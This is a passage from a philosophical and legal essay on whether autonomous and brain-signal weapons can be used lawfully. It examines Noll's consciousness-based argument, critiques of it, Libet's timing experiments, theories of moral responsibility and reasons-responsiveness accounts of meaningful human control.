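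### From seeing a target to judging it

Noll distinguishes cognition from recognition. Cognition is perceiving something, such as a flash of ultraviolet light. Recognition is reviewing what one has perceived and matching it against criteria, such as those for a combatant or a civilian. The jet's computer needs only cognition, because that kind of light in that situation is enough to trigger the decoys. The soldier in the city also needs recognition, and ideally she can explain her decision in words afterwards.

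His case against the brain-signal weapon has five steps:

1. Anyone who applies the law of war must recognise who and what is a lawful target, and must judge whether the expected civilian harm is excessive.
2. These tasks take reasoning, and judging excess also takes imagination.
3. People reason and imagine in this way consciously, and it takes time.
4. The brain-signal weapon is fast because it acts before its operator is conscious of the target.
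5. So its operator cannot apply the law, and a conscious check before each attack would cost the weapon its advantage.

The second step rests mainly on proportionality. An attacker has to expect losses, which means imagining them. She then has to weigh civilian deaths against military gain, although no common unit measures both. The officer who considers a strike beside a pumping station would have to picture a district without water for weeks and decide how much destroying a weapons store is worth. It is hard to believe that anyone does this in a fifth of a second.

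Noll states the third step cautiously, saying it is hard, at first sight, to see how such reasoning could happen subconsciously and at the required speed. This argument is persuasive for proportionality but less so for distinction, because experienced soldiers often seem to tell a fighter from a civilian at a glance and can explain afterwards what they saw.

Such a soldier still differs from the drone operator, because he fires, and he knows that he has fired and at whom. She only looks at pictures while the weapon picks up a signal from her brain, and she may never learn which picture set it off. The signal resembles the activity Benjamin Libet recorded in the 1980s before people reported deciding to move. Noll says that she supplies signals and is "no operator at all". Her case supports the view that someone must perform the attack and be able to account for it, but Noll needs the stronger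 claim that the judgment itself must be conscious.

### Why a commander cannot fill the gap

In 2008 Stephen White argued in an American law journal that nobody could prosecute war crimes committed with brain-controlled weapons, because no court could establish the operator's mens rea. He proposed holding military superiors and the weapons' developers responsible under the doctrine of command responsibility, which makes superiors answerable for their subordinates' crimes if they failed to prevent or punish them. Noll agrees about mens rea but rejects the remedy, because the doctrine presupposes a subordinate who is conscious and so could commit a crime. If the operator never decides anything, she commits no crime for which her commander could answer.

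Noll is right about command responsibility in this technical sense, but commanders are also responsible for what they do themselves. A commander who sends a weapon into a crowded market, knowing that it cannot tell fighters from shoppers, makes a conscious decision of her own, and a court would not need a guilty subordinate to convict her. Noll mentions that one could trace the jet's decoys back to whoever activated the system, but he deliberately excludes this person when he examines the brain-signal weapon.

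He has a more practical worry about commanders who review attacks. Only the reviewer would be able to take in the whole situation, so she would in effect be the weapon's operator and would need a superior of her own. She would also be under pressure to approve attacks, because the weapon's account of its surroundings would seem to be backed by neuroscience and she would know that every second she spent thinking slowed the system down. The officer from the hypothetical strike is under much the same pressure, though her software doesn't read anyone's brain.

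### Software trained on lawyers

Noll then imagines a machine that might prove him wrong, though he stresses that he is not proposing it. A large group of experts on the law of war, from every continent, work through simulated attacks and state their legal judgments aloud while devices record their brain activity and eye movements. A group of non-experts does the same. By comparing the two groups, researchers identify the decision patterns and range of outcomes typical of experts, and programmers code these into a weapon. The experts then watch the software decide many more cases and correct it where they think it is wrong. Once in service, it handles standard cases faster than any human and alerts a commander and a legal adviser to unusual ones.

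Noll concedes that a state with this software could apply the law if thoughts, perceptions and beliefs are nothing but the activity of neurons. A recording of the experts' brains could then capture their legal judgment in full. He quotes the American law professor Henry Greely as an example of someone who holds this view of the mind. The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker call such views a degenerate form of Cartesianism, in which the brain has the abilities that Descartes gave the mind.

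Noll prefers the thesis of embodied cognition, which holds that thinking depends heavily on the body beyond the brain. If the law of war was written for people who perceive and judge with the same body, it may produce different results when one person perceives and someone or something else judges. Noll thinks that if embodied cognition is true, there are strong reasons to deny that operators of neuroweapons can apply the law. He thinks the reasons are moderately strong if one only rejects the reduction of mind to brain.

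So his conclusion depends on an unsettled dispute about the mind, as he acknowledges. The embodiment thesis may also be the wrong support for it. A body can shape thinking that never becomes conscious, so the thesis doesn't show that consciousness is necessary. Armies also separated perception from judgment long before anyone imagined neuroweapons. In the First World War, observers telephoned corrections to gunners who could not see what they were shelling. The diplomats who drafted the 1977 rules knew about artillery, so they can hardly have meant the rules only for people who see their targets.

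Noll also answers that the software would lose language, because it would reduce the experts' knowledge to a procedure and a set of outcomes, cut off from discussion with colleagues. He borrows an image from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who wrote that the river is built into the hydroelectric plant more than the plant is built into the river. In the same way, the lawyers would become raw material for a weapon. Noll argues that armies have legal advisers talk to commanders because nobody can write distinction and proportionality out as a program.

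This argument is better, and it needs no theory of the mind. Lawyers who discuss the pumping station may notice something none of them had considered, and change their view of earlier cases too. Software that reproduces their verdicts cannot do that. It is supposed to pass unusual cases to humans, but it must first detect that a case is unusual, and on a list of targets the store beside the pumping station looks like any other weapons store. Günther (2026), in *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, examines a similar hope, that AI might perfect legal norms until they give one correct answer in every case, and calls it a false ideal.

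But human experts do not always deliberate as Noll describes. Kendall (2019), in *Law's Ends*, cites an exercise among Israeli military lawyers and ethicists. Each participant wrote down how many civilian deaths they would accept as proportionate, and the group took the average, which was 3.14. This resembles what the imaginary software does, and it leaves out the conversation that Noll wants to protect.

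### Law as text and code as command

In a 2019 book chapter, "War by Algorithm: The End of Law?", Noll extended the argument from brain-signal weapons to algorithmic warfare in general. Kendall, an international lawyer whose response appeared in the same book, explains the chapter's central contrast between law and code. In the monotheistic religions, and later in secular states, law is a text outside any particular person, which Noll calls "excarnate" law. Through consciousness, people incarnate it, or make it their own, by studying it and complying with it. Law in war is thus a kind of call to use weapons responsibly, and it requires people who can respond to it and answer for their response. Code is a command that acts on the world when it runs, without anyone first making it their own.

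In *On the Future Perfect of Artificial Intelligence and War*, a review of the book, Gordon (2021) describes the contrast as between study and training. People who study a legal text argue about what it means and how it applies. A neural network adjusts itself to sample data and then executes what it has learned, with no comparable opportunity for critical reflection. According to Noll, people trust the result partly because the network is modelled on the brain, which they assume is rational. He concludes that it is "not possible to subject algorithmic forms of warfare to the law".

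Gordon also argues that nobody can test beforehand what autonomous weapons will do to war, because that would take a parallel history. He therefore considers using them a gamble with parts of the world and its population. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, said in 2021 that it was a moral imperative to pursue the hypothesis that autonomous weapons would be a humanitarian good. Gordon replies that this is not a hypothesis, since nobody can test it. His objection is rather broad, because nobody could have tested beforehand what the machine gun would do to war either. Armies can still test narrower claims, such as whether a weapon recognises an ambulance.

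Noll rejects the choice of "either man or machine", so he is not straightforwardly defending humans against machines. He thinks that contemporary weapon systems mix human and machine properties so thoroughly that no one can separate them, and that the relation between law and algorithms cannot be reduced to a simple hierarchy. Gordon therefore warns that Noll's blunt conclusion is a bit misleading on its own.

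Noll's argument therefore only partly supports campaigners. According to the agency assumption, force stays under rules only if a conscious, responsible human controls it. Noll gives reasons to think that such a human is necessary, but on his view having one may not be enough. An officer who joins a system that selects targets becomes part of a mixture of human and machine, and her presence does not by itself bring the system back under the law.

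### Whose law, and whose consciousness

Kendall accepts Noll's argument about law and the inhuman but questions his picture of law. That picture comes from a Western tradition that runs from the Torah through Roman and canon law to modern codes, and it gives individual consciousness a privileged place. It doesn't seem to account for the legal orders that existed elsewhere before colonisation. Its Western origin does not make it false, and every state has now joined the Geneva Conventions. But if other legal traditions do not rely on individuals studying a text, then Noll has described how one kind of law binds people, and his conclusion about law in general goes too far.

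Kendall also notes that the traditional subject of international law is the state. A state is made up of conscious people, but it answers for violations as a single body. Noll could reply that a state can understand its treaties only through people. But those people could be far from the weapon and could have done the thinking months earlier.

Kendall's most radical reply is that the law of war is itself violent. European powers began to codify it in the later nineteenth century, while also making treaties to divide Africa. In the 1920s British and American lawyers debated rules for aerial bombing almost entirely with European examples, although air forces were then bombing mainly colonies. The law still permits attackers to kill civilians as long as the number is not excessive, and Kendall expects powerful states to try out autonomous weapons on the territory of weaker ones. She therefore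 doubts that bringing the weapons under this law would achieve much.

Kendall puts more hope in people who refuse to build autonomous weapons. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage with AI. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. As Kendall reports, the Pentagon awarded further contracts to another firm, and Google dropped its promise in February 2025. Her history is a serious criticism of the law of war, but it does not show that people in weaker states would be safer without that law.

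Williams (2021), in *Locating LAWS*, asks who counts as the human in "meaningful human control". He finds that writers on accountability assume "a consciously acting agent, able to take responsibility for their actions", which is almost exactly the agency assumption. In his view this agent is an idealised Western, rational, white man. Daoist and Confucian thinkers and Andean indigenous peoples understand people through their relationships with others, which for Andean peoples include the rest of the living world. From that standpoint it is a mistake to start with a single conscious individual and ask what he controls.

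Williams also has a more practical complaint. People in countries such as Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen have lived under armed drones, but he found no interest among researchers in what these people think control should mean, or which tasks they would let an autonomous weapon do. He doesn't predict their answers, which he says can come only from research done with them.

Some of them may want much the same as the campaigners in Geneva. In *The machines must not choose who dies*, Owuamanam (2026) draws on humanitarian work in the Global South and warns that people who can neither make such weapons nor defend themselves against them will suffer most. Yet Owuamanam proposes a binding treaty and meaningful human control over every attack on a human being. Non-Western governments at the UN talks also base many of their objections on the law of war. Williams takes this as a sign of how narrow the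 debate is, but it could equally mean that the idea of a responsible human appeals to more people than he suggests.

Gordon is surprised by a different omission. Neither Noll's chapter nor the rest of the book uses the work of feminist scholars such as Donna Haraway, Rosi Braidotti and Lucy Suchman, who had long studied how humans and machines combine. Haraway had already used the cyborg, part human and part machine, to challenge the choice that Noll rejects. Suchman had watched people struggle with a photocopier to learn how people and machines understand, or fail to understand, each other's actions. Watching officers at their screens in the same way would show more about who is judging than a general statement that humans and machines have merged. Williams does draw on feminist work, including Emily Jones's question whether technologically enhanced soldiers exercise human control at all.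 The drone operator with electrodes on her head is an extreme example of such a soldier.

### After machine vision

Noll's premise that people spot targets faster than computers is out of date. Project Maven was already training software to find objects in drone footage in 2017, and Kendall recounts that a member of the project told reporters that analysts should no longer have to "stare and count". Current software can detect objects in an image within a few hundredths of a second, well under the 200 milliseconds the brain takes. This removes most of the military reason for connecting an operator's brain to a weapon, at least for targets that software has been trained to find.

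This does not undermine Noll's legal argument, which doesn't depend on who is faster. Software that spots a lorry in an instant has achieved cognition, but recognition still requires someone or something to judge whether the lorry is carrying ammunition to the front or flour to a bakery. Without the drone operator, however, the brain-signal weapon would be like the jet with its decoys, only more dangerous. The jet can do without recognition because it only has to divert a missile. A weapon that attacked people in a city without recognition would be indiscriminate, whether or not law requires consciousness.

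Progress with language is a bigger problem for Noll's argument. In 2014 he could rely on the experts' usual contrast between humans, who imagine and reason, and computers, which calculate. The leading models can now describe what a district would go through without water and weigh this against the value of a weapons store. They can take part in the conversation that Noll feared the software would end. But a model that reasons about a strike in words may take seconds or minutes, far too long to stop a missile, so the trade-off between speed and judgment that Noll found in the brain applies to machines too.

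He could reply that a model only processes the text of the law, whereas a person understands that the law is addressed to her. But his conclusion would then rest on the claim that only a conscious being can take a rule as addressed to itself, and no longer on the need for language and imagination. In the 2019 chapter, as Kendall and Gordon present it, the main support for that claim is the history of how people have received and studied law. That history shows that law has had conscious readers so far, which is weak evidence that only conscious beings could read it as law.

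*On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) offers a more modest version of the argument. Lawmakers designed the law of war with human abilities and limits in mind, so critics have reason to doubt that it fits machines, even though humans often break it. This version requires no theory of consciousness, but it does need evidence about how well people and machines perform under the law.

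## How much consciousness responsibility requires

The word "conscious" has several meanings, and premise 2 of the agency assumption is much easier to defend on some of them than on others. A being is phenomenally conscious if it has experiences, meaning that there is something it is like to be that being, for instance when it sees a red light or dreads a decision. Awareness means having information and being able to use it. A person can be aware of what she is doing without being aware of what makes it right or wrong.

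Suppose the officer approves the strike on the weapons store beside the pumping station. If her decision is phenomenally conscious, it feels like something to make it. She is aware of what she is doing if she knows her click will send an aircraft to destroy the building. She would lack this awareness if she thought she was forwarding the file to a colleague. She is aware of the moral significance of her act if she also knows the facts that count for or against it, for example that the strike will leave a district without water.

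Philosophers disagree about how much awareness a person needs to be blameworthy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) explains. An officer approving a strike may know that sixty people will die for lack of water and consider this acceptable. Some philosophers think that knowing this fact is enough, while others require her to believe that the strike is wrong. They also disagree about whether she must have the thought in mind as she clicks to approve the strike, or whether she can believe it the way people believe their own address while thinking of something else.

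When Horowitz and Scharre ask for "informed, conscious decisions", they most plausibly mean awareness of moral significance. The person in their light-bulb example has experiences and is aware of pressing a button, but Horowitz and Scharre do not count this as meaningful control.

### Levy's case for awareness

The philosopher Neil Levy argues in *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014) that people are morally responsible for an act only if they are conscious of the facts that give it its moral significance. He doesn't claim that this consciousness is enough. He still holds the view, which he defended in an earlier book, that luck prevents anyone from being truly responsible for anything.

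Levy's condition is less strict than it sounds. Gregg Caruso (2015), in *Précis of Neil Levy's Consciousness and Moral Responsibility*, explains that by consciousness Levy means awareness, not experience. The information must be shaping what the person thinks or does, and she must be able to recall it easily for use in her reasoning, without a leading question. On this view, what matters is what she believes the facts are, so an officer who approves a strike on a school she believes is full of children can be to blame even if the school is empty.

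Levy bases his argument on the global workspace theory of consciousness, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. According to this theory, the mind contains many specialised systems working in parallel. Most information stays within a few of them, but conscious information reaches a wide range of them at once. A fact that someone is aware of can therefore interact with her other beliefs, her values and her plans, any of which can change what she does about it. A fact that stays in one system can still trigger a routine, but she cannot check that routine against everything else she knows and cares about.

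On 24 May 1987 a Canadian, Kenneth Parks, got up from the couch, put on his shoes and jacket, and drove 23 kilometres to his in-laws' home. He choked his father-in-law unconscious and stabbed his mother-in-law to death. At his murder trial Parks said he had been sleepwalking. He and several relatives had a history of sleepwalking, his memory of the night was fragmentary, and two sleep studies found abnormalities. The court acquitted him, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the verdict.

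Levy explains how a sleepwalker could do so much using the idea of action scripts, which are chains of movements that people have practised so often that each one triggers the next, as when a driver changes gear. In a less terrible case, a woman who had taken a sleeping pill got out of bed, logged on to her email and sent three messages in six minutes, inviting friends to dinner and drinks. She remembered nothing afterwards. People following such scripts respond to some features of their surroundings, such as the layout of the streets, but only to those they have learned to respond to through practice.

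If Parks was sleepwalking, he was not aware that he was stabbing an innocent woman or that she was begging him to stop. Levy concludes that Parks was not responsible on either of two leading theories. One holds people responsible for acts that express their values, but Parks never weighed these facts against his values. The other requires control, meaning the ability to recognise reasons and act on them, but the automatic script guiding his behaviour responded to hardly any reasons.

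People who are wide awake can also miss what matters about their own choices. Caruso reports a 2005 experiment in which subjects compared a man and a woman as candidates for police chief. One candidate was streetwise but had little formal education, and the other was well educated but not streetwise. Subjects preferred the man whichever description he had, and they rated his strength as the more important one. Levy thinks subjects who would have rejected the choice if they had noticed it was sexist are not directly responsible for its sexism, because they had assessed only the reason they made up.

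Levy judges another well-known experiment differently. Theology students on their way to give a talk passed a man slumped in a doorway, moaning. Ten per cent of those told to hurry stopped to help, compared with 63 per cent of those without a time limit. The students may not have noticed how much the hurry affected them, but they knew they were walking past someone who seemed to need help. Levy thinks this awareness is enough to make them responsible.

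The officer could resemble either group. If a long queue of targets makes her quicker to approve, she is like the students, provided she knows that people will probably die. She is more like the people who chose the police chief if the software's high confidence score leads her to see a blurred shape as a rocket and she then sincerely gives the shape as her reason. She makes a conscious decision in both cases, so both would satisfy a rule that requires one.

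### The dog in the hot car

George Sher defends the opposite view in *Who Knew?* (2009), arguing against what he calls the searchlight view. According to Jotwell, an online journal of legal reviews, awareness on the searchlight view is like a beam of light, and people are not responsible for anything the beam is too dim or too narrow to reach.

Sher argues from cases. In the best known, Alessandra drives to school on a very hot day to collect her children and leaves the family dog, Sheba, in the van. Collecting them has never taken long before, but this time she walks into a dispute about bad behaviour and an unwise punishment. It takes several hours to sort out, and she forgets the dog. When she returns, Sheba is unconscious from the heat. Alessandra never decided to leave Sheba there for hours, is not indifferent to her, and could not have foreseen the delay. Even so, many people think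 she is to blame.

Saying that Alessandra should have known better only adds a second failure of which she was also unaware, so Sher needs further conditions. According to *Who Knew* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that a person who doesn't realise an act is wrong is still responsible if she had evidence that it was, if missing the evidence falls below a standard that applies to her, and if she missed it because of her own attitudes, dispositions and traits. The standard covers what she could recognise and needed to recognise to do her duty. On this view, the officer would be responsible if a map on her screen showed the pumping station and she overlooked it because she habitually reads only the summary, but not if the software had left the station off the map.

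At first sight, the law of negligence supports Sher's view. Courts ask whether a driver who hit a pedestrian took the care that a reasonable person would have taken, and she cannot escape liability by proving that she wasn't paying attention. Under the Model Penal Code, an influential American draft of criminal law from 1962, reckless people disregard a serious risk they are aware of, whereas negligent people fail to notice a risk they should be aware of.

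But a civil court that orders the driver to pay may only be deciding who should bear the cost of the accident. Criminal punishment for negligence is harder to explain this way because a conviction expresses blame, although legislators may also want to frighten people into being more attentive. War crimes usually require a more demanding form of mens rea than negligence, so the officer who overlooked the pumping station might have broken the rule on precautions without committing a war crime.

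Levy tries to explain away the reaction to Alessandra by suggesting that people see the suffering dog, infer that she did not care enough, and blame her for that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence from Murray and colleagues (2019), who found that people mainly consider whether someone had an adequate opportunity to remember. This makes Levy's explanation less likely, but the reaction could still be unjustified even if it is common.

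A better objection, from the reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, is that "responsible" may mean different things in different cases. In another of Sher's examples, a ferry pilot daydreams and runs onto rocks that are marked on the chart. Whether he should lose his licence, whether his friends should think less of him, and whether he deserves prison may depend on different kinds of awareness. An army would have good reason to take the officer off targeting work because she keeps missing things, even if she doesn't deserve punishment for missing them.

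A very strict awareness requirement also has consequences that few people accept. Suppose the officer did not know about the pumping station because she had skipped a briefing on the district's water supply. The philosophers Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen argue that she is to blame for the strike only if she is to blame for her ignorance. For that, she must have known that skipping the briefing was wrong, or her failure to know this must have come from an earlier fault. Her blame must ultimately trace back to something she did while believing that, all things considered, she should not do it. Much ordinary carelessness probably has no such origin, so it would be blameless. Most philosophers take this as a sign that the argument is flawed. Levy's 2014 book avoids part of the problem by requiring awareness of the facts, but not a belief that the act is wrong.

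Research on attention raises doubts about Levy's contrast between flexible awareness and rigid scripts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility* discusses Randy, who promises to buy bourbon on his way to work, starts thinking about a paper he is writing, and drives past the shop. According to a leading model, the mind ranks the things a person could attend to by how much they would serve his aims, and updates the ranking as his situation changes. If this is right, a process Randy is unaware of still responds to his reasons, and some philosophers conclude that he had enough control to be responsible for forgetting. One could also argue that he is excused, because the ranking was mistaken by his own standards and left him ignorant of what he most needed to think about. In either case, sleepwalking is a poor model for an officer whose attention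 wanders.

### Attitudes that nobody has examined

Nomy Arpaly and Angela Smith reject Levy's condition for a different reason. They think praise and blame are responses to how much people care about what matters morally, and people can be wrong or ignorant about how much they care.

Arpaly's main example is Huckleberry Finn, the boy in Mark Twain's novel who helps Jim escape from slavery. Huck believes he is doing wrong by stealing from Jim's owner. Arpaly thinks he helps because he responds to Jim's humanity, though he could not bring this reason to mind, and that he deserves praise for helping. Paulina Sliwa replies that people earn praise for doing the right thing intentionally, which Huck cannot do without knowing what the right thing is. Zimmerman even thinks Huck is to blame, because he did what he believed to be wrong.

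Smith extends the idea to things that people fail to notice or remember. Someone who forgets a close friend's birthday may reveal that the friend matters less to him than he thought. The officer might read the civilian estimates carefully for one district of a city and skim them for another, without ever noticing. On Smith's view, the habit can show that she cares less about the people in the second district, and they could justly resent it.

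Levy would answer that the habit is not really hers until she has had a chance to compare it with her values. That seems too generous if she has been skimming those estimates for years. But one missed estimate at the end of a night shift is weak evidence of what she cares about, and Smith's view does little to help distinguish fatigue from contempt. Smith and Levy may also disagree less than they appear to. Smith is mainly concerned with whether an attitude belongs to someone and reflects badly on her, while Levy is more concerned with whether she deserves blame or punishment, which is harder to justify if she could not have known what she was doing.

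### Libet's clock

*Time of Conscious Intention to Act* (Libet, Gleason and colleagues, 1983) reports an experiment that seems to threaten the idea that consciousness plays any role in action. Students flexed their fingers or wrist whenever they felt like it, while watching a spot of light circle a small screen every 2.56 seconds. After each movement, they reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow change in voltage that begins before people move voluntarily. Because it is too faint to make out in a single trial, the researchers averaged 40 movements at a time. They also had the students time faint pulses to the skin, to check how accurately they could time events using the spot.

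Libet's team concluded from data on five students that the brain begins to initiate even a free and spontaneous act unconsciously. When the students said that all their movements had been spontaneous, the readiness potential began on average about 350 milliseconds before the reported urge to move, and always at least 150 milliseconds before it. When they had planned some of the movements, the gap was about 800 milliseconds. *Volition and the Brain* (Frith and Haggard, 2018) puts the average start of the brain activity at 635 milliseconds before the movement and the urge at about 200.

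They thought a person still had 150 to 200 milliseconds in which to stop the movement, and some students reported urges they had not acted on. They also wrote that their evidence did not exclude conscious control when people deliberate before acting.

Researchers discovered the readiness potential in 1965, and for more than forty years most of them assumed that it was a sign of the brain preparing a particular movement. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, offered another explanation. Activity in the brain drifts up and down at random all the time, and someone who has agreed to move at some point, but has no reason to choose one moment over another, moves when the activity happens to cross a threshold. In outline, their model is:

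change in activity = (push − leak × current activity) × time step + random noise

The push is the weak pressure from knowing that one is supposed to move soon, and the leak pulls high activity back down. Researchers who study the readiness potential average only the stretches of recording that end in a movement, which are those in which activity reached the threshold. Because activity changes gradually, it was usually already high shortly before. The average therefore climbs steadily, even if nothing in the brain was preparing a movement when the climb began.

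The team chose the model's settings to match how long people waited before moving, and with those settings the model also closely reproduced the shape of the readiness potential. They then repeated Libet's task but sometimes interrupted it with a click, at which people had to press a button as fast as possible. If activity drifts all the time, it should sometimes be close to the threshold when the click comes, and people should then react faster. Fast responses did follow a slow build-up that had begun well before the click, even though people couldn't predict when it would come. On this account, the brain commits to moving only about 150 milliseconds beforehand, which is close to when people report the urge. The team called Libet's contrary conclusion "unfounded", but acknowledged that they had shown only what the readiness potential could be.

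A later test suggests that more than random drift precedes a voluntary movement. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018) had people wait for a target to appear. In some trials people could skip the wait whenever they chose, and in others the researchers told them when to skip. Brain activity became more similar across trials before people skipped by choice than before they skipped on instruction, which points to a consistent process of preparation. The accumulator model could reproduce this only if the random noise also decreased before a voluntary movement.

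The reported times are uncertain too. *Manipulations of Libet clock parameters affect intention timing awareness* found that they depend on how the experimenter sets up the clock. Frith and Haggard describe a study that interrupted people with tones. Its results suggested that people start thinking about moving about 1.4 seconds before they move, well before they would report an urge. *Probing for intentions*, by contrast, concluded that the early part of the readiness potential does not reflect awareness of preparing to move. Its introduction describes the signal's role as still contested.

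### Decisions made in seconds

Even if Libet was right about finger movements, little follows for the officer. *Action fluency and conscious intention* uses a definition of a voluntary act as typically conscious, spontaneous, free of immediate external triggers, and directed at a goal or responsive to reasons. Libet's students had no trigger and no reason to prefer one moment to another, whereas the officer has both, because the software proposes a target and she is supposed to consider whether to attack it. The impulse to move her finger may begin before she notices it, but by then she can already have judged that the building is a weapons store and that the strike would cut off the water.

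Levy thinks that Libet's work is irrelevant to responsibility for much the same reason. He argues that people should want their conscious consideration of reasons to affect what they do, which it can do even if they don't consciously start each movement. A commander who sets the rules for a missile defence system may have considered them for weeks. Her responsibility is the same even though the system later fires faster than anyone could feel an urge.

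The timings matter more for soldiers who storm a room. With half a second to act, a soldier may have fired before he could register that the person in the doorway was holding a phone. Training may still have made his reaction lawful, and he or his instructors may be responsible for how he trained. But if he was never aware of the phone, then under Levy's condition he is not directly responsible for ignoring it.

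An officer with twenty seconds to decide may still not decide consciously in the sense that matters. Twenty seconds is about thirty times the interval between the start of brain activity and the movement in Libet's experiment, so she has ample time to become aware of wanting to click. But she may need all of it to read the location and the confidence score, and never consider the pumping station. Laboratory measurements of the urge to move cannot establish how long she needs, because that depends on how many facts matter and how easy they are to find.

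### Responsibility without experience

None of this requires the officer to have experiences. Philosophers use the word "zombie" for an imaginary being that behaves exactly as a human does but has no experiences. A zombie twin of the officer would read the same screen, notice the pumping station, refuse the strike and explain why. When she made a mistake, she would apologise and be more careful the next time.

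The best argument for holding the twin responsible is that she has everything that made it fair to hold the officer responsible. She can recognise reasons, weigh them and change her conduct. As Levy notes, zombies "lack nothing in the way of awareness", so she meets his condition. If she approved an unlawful strike after reading that sixty civilians would die, she could not plead that she hadn't known or couldn't have refused. It is hard to see how an inner feeling would have given her a better opportunity to do the right thing. Courts have never tried to establish that a defendant has experiences, though that may only be because nobody doubts it.

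The best argument on the other side starts from the purpose of blame and punishment. People who blame a wrongdoer often want her to feel remorse, and punishment is meant to be bad for the person who receives it. The twin would say she was sorry but feel no remorse, and prison would not be unpleasant for her. If being responsible means deserving to suffer for a wrong, she cannot be responsible, because she cannot suffer. She may also lack some understanding of the wrong itself. She could list the effects of thirst, but she would never have been thirsty, and a decision to let people die of it may require someone who knows what thirst is like. This is close to the argument from human dignity.

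The second argument is convincing about deserved suffering but less convincing about the other parts of responsibility. Someone can owe an explanation, an apology or a change of behaviour without deserving pain, and the twin could provide all three. It is harder to say whether her understanding of thirst is deficient, since by definition the deficiency would never affect anything she said or did. Those who think it matters anyway are making a claim about what victims are owed, which does not imply that the twin cannot follow a rule. This leaves open whether any AI system is like her.

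### What is left of premise 2

Premise 2 is that grasping a rule and acting on it requires consciousness. If "consciousness" means experience, the premise is unproven. If it means having the rule in mind at the moment of action, the premise is false, because a veteran who lowers his rifle at the sight of a red cross follows the rule against attacking medics without thinking of it.

It is more plausible as a claim about awareness of facts, particularly for a rule like proportionality. To apply that rule to the pumping station, the officer has to consider together a line on a map, what people need water for, the value of some weapons and the purpose of the rule. If Levy is broadly right about how the mind works, she can do this reliably only with facts she is aware of. But she need not do it at the moment of the strike, and someone else could have done it when planning the operation. She can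 also break a rule by overlooking a fact she is unaware of, since a rule about taking care also applies to people who fail to notice what they should have noticed.

A defensible version of premise 2 would therefore say that an agent can follow rules of this kind only if she can become aware of the relevant facts and let them change what she does. This condition concerns how an agent uses information, so it doesn't exclude machines by definition, and premise 4 would need separate support. The officer would also need more than awareness to meet it. She might read every figure on her screen, understand what each one means for the people near the building, and approve the strike in circumstances where no figure, however high, would have led her to refuse.

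## Control as responsiveness to reasons

Reasons-responsiveness is the capacity to recognise reasons and to behave differently when the reasons differ. An officer who would approve a strike no matter what her screen showed lacks this capacity. The leading philosophical account of meaningful human control starts from reasons-responsiveness and does not require anyone to make a conscious choice at the moment a weapon fires.

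The underlying theory comes from *Responsibility and Control* (1998), by the American philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. They argue that people are morally responsible for what they do when they have guidance control over it. In one of their examples, Sally turns right in a driving-school car with dual controls. Her instructor would have forced the car to the right if she had tried to go anywhere else, but the instructor does nothing, and Sally guides the car. On this view, responsibility depends on the process that actually led to the action, and doesn't require the power to bring about a different outcome. Fischer and Ravizza call this process the mechanism, and it must be moderately responsive to reasons and the agent's own.

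### Testing the officer and the software

A moderately responsive mechanism recognises reasons regularly, in a pattern that other people can understand. An officer who saw that 40 deaths were too many for a few rifles, but thought 50 acceptable, would not show such a pattern. The mechanism need only be weakly able to act on the reasons it recognises, meaning that in at least some circumstances it would lead the agent to do otherwise because there was good reason to. Fischer and Ravizza require less here because someone who sees that an act is wrong and does it anyway is clearly to blame. A stricter test would excuse her because she tends not to do what she knows she should.

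To test a mechanism, one changes the facts of a case and asks what the same mechanism would have done. Suppose the officer approves a strike on a weapons store where the software predicts two civilian deaths. The software withdraws a proposal when its estimate of deaths from the blast passes a fixed limit, but it has no data on who lives in the building or where the district's water comes from.

| Change to the case | Officer when she deliberates | Officer when she clicks from habit | Software |
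|---|---|---|---|
| None | Approves | Approves | Proposes the strike |
| Expected deaths from the blast rise from 2 to 60 | Refuses | Approves | Withdraws the proposal |
| Washing on a balcony suggests that families live there | Refuses | Approves | Proposes the strike |
| The strike would also cut off the district's water | Refuses | Approves | Proposes the strike |
| The blast estimate is 60, and her commander wants a quick yes | Sees that she should refuse, but approves | Approves | Withdraws the proposal |

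When the officer deliberates, she recognises the reason against the strike in all four changed cases and acts on it in three. That is enough for guidance control, so she is responsible even for giving in to her commander. When she clicks from habit, she recognises none of these reasons and lacks guidance control over the strike, though she may be to blame for letting the habit take over. The software responds to only one kind of reason.

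A weak ability to act on reasons is probably not enough for control. The philosopher Alfred Mele raised this objection using the example of an agoraphobic man who would leave his house only if it caught fire. The man responds to one very strong reason, but it seems harsh to blame him for staying indoors the rest of the time. Likewise, an officer who would refuse a strike only if she saw her own brother in the building has very little control over whom she kills.

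It is also unclear how to tell one mechanism from another. If looking at the screen and clicking is a single mechanism, then the officer's habitual clicking counts as responsive to reasons because she responds to them when she deliberates. Fischer and Ravizza relied on intuition to settle such questions.

The second requirement, that the mechanism be the agent's own, excludes people who act under hypnosis or after brainwashing. They may respond to reasons, but the reasons are someone else's. Agents make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. They must see that their decisions affect the world and that other people may fairly praise or blame them for the effects, and they must have good evidence for both beliefs. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows that the method is random and can't use it to avoid blame for the result.

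### Why the account builds on compatibilism

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) adapted Fischer and Ravizza's account of guidance control to machines. They chose it partly because Fischer and Ravizza are compatibilists, who think people can be responsible for their actions even if earlier causes fully explain them.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven found two rival views less useful. Libertarians about free will believe that responsible people have a special power to escape the causes acting on them. If only humans have that power, any decision delegated to a machine might seem to fall outside human responsibility. Sceptics, such as Levy, think that nobody is ever truly responsible, which leaves no difference between good and bad control for a theory to explain. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also set aside the older compatibilism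 of Hobbes and Hume, on which people act freely if they act on their own desires without coercion. On that view, a person who presses a button whenever a light goes on acts freely.

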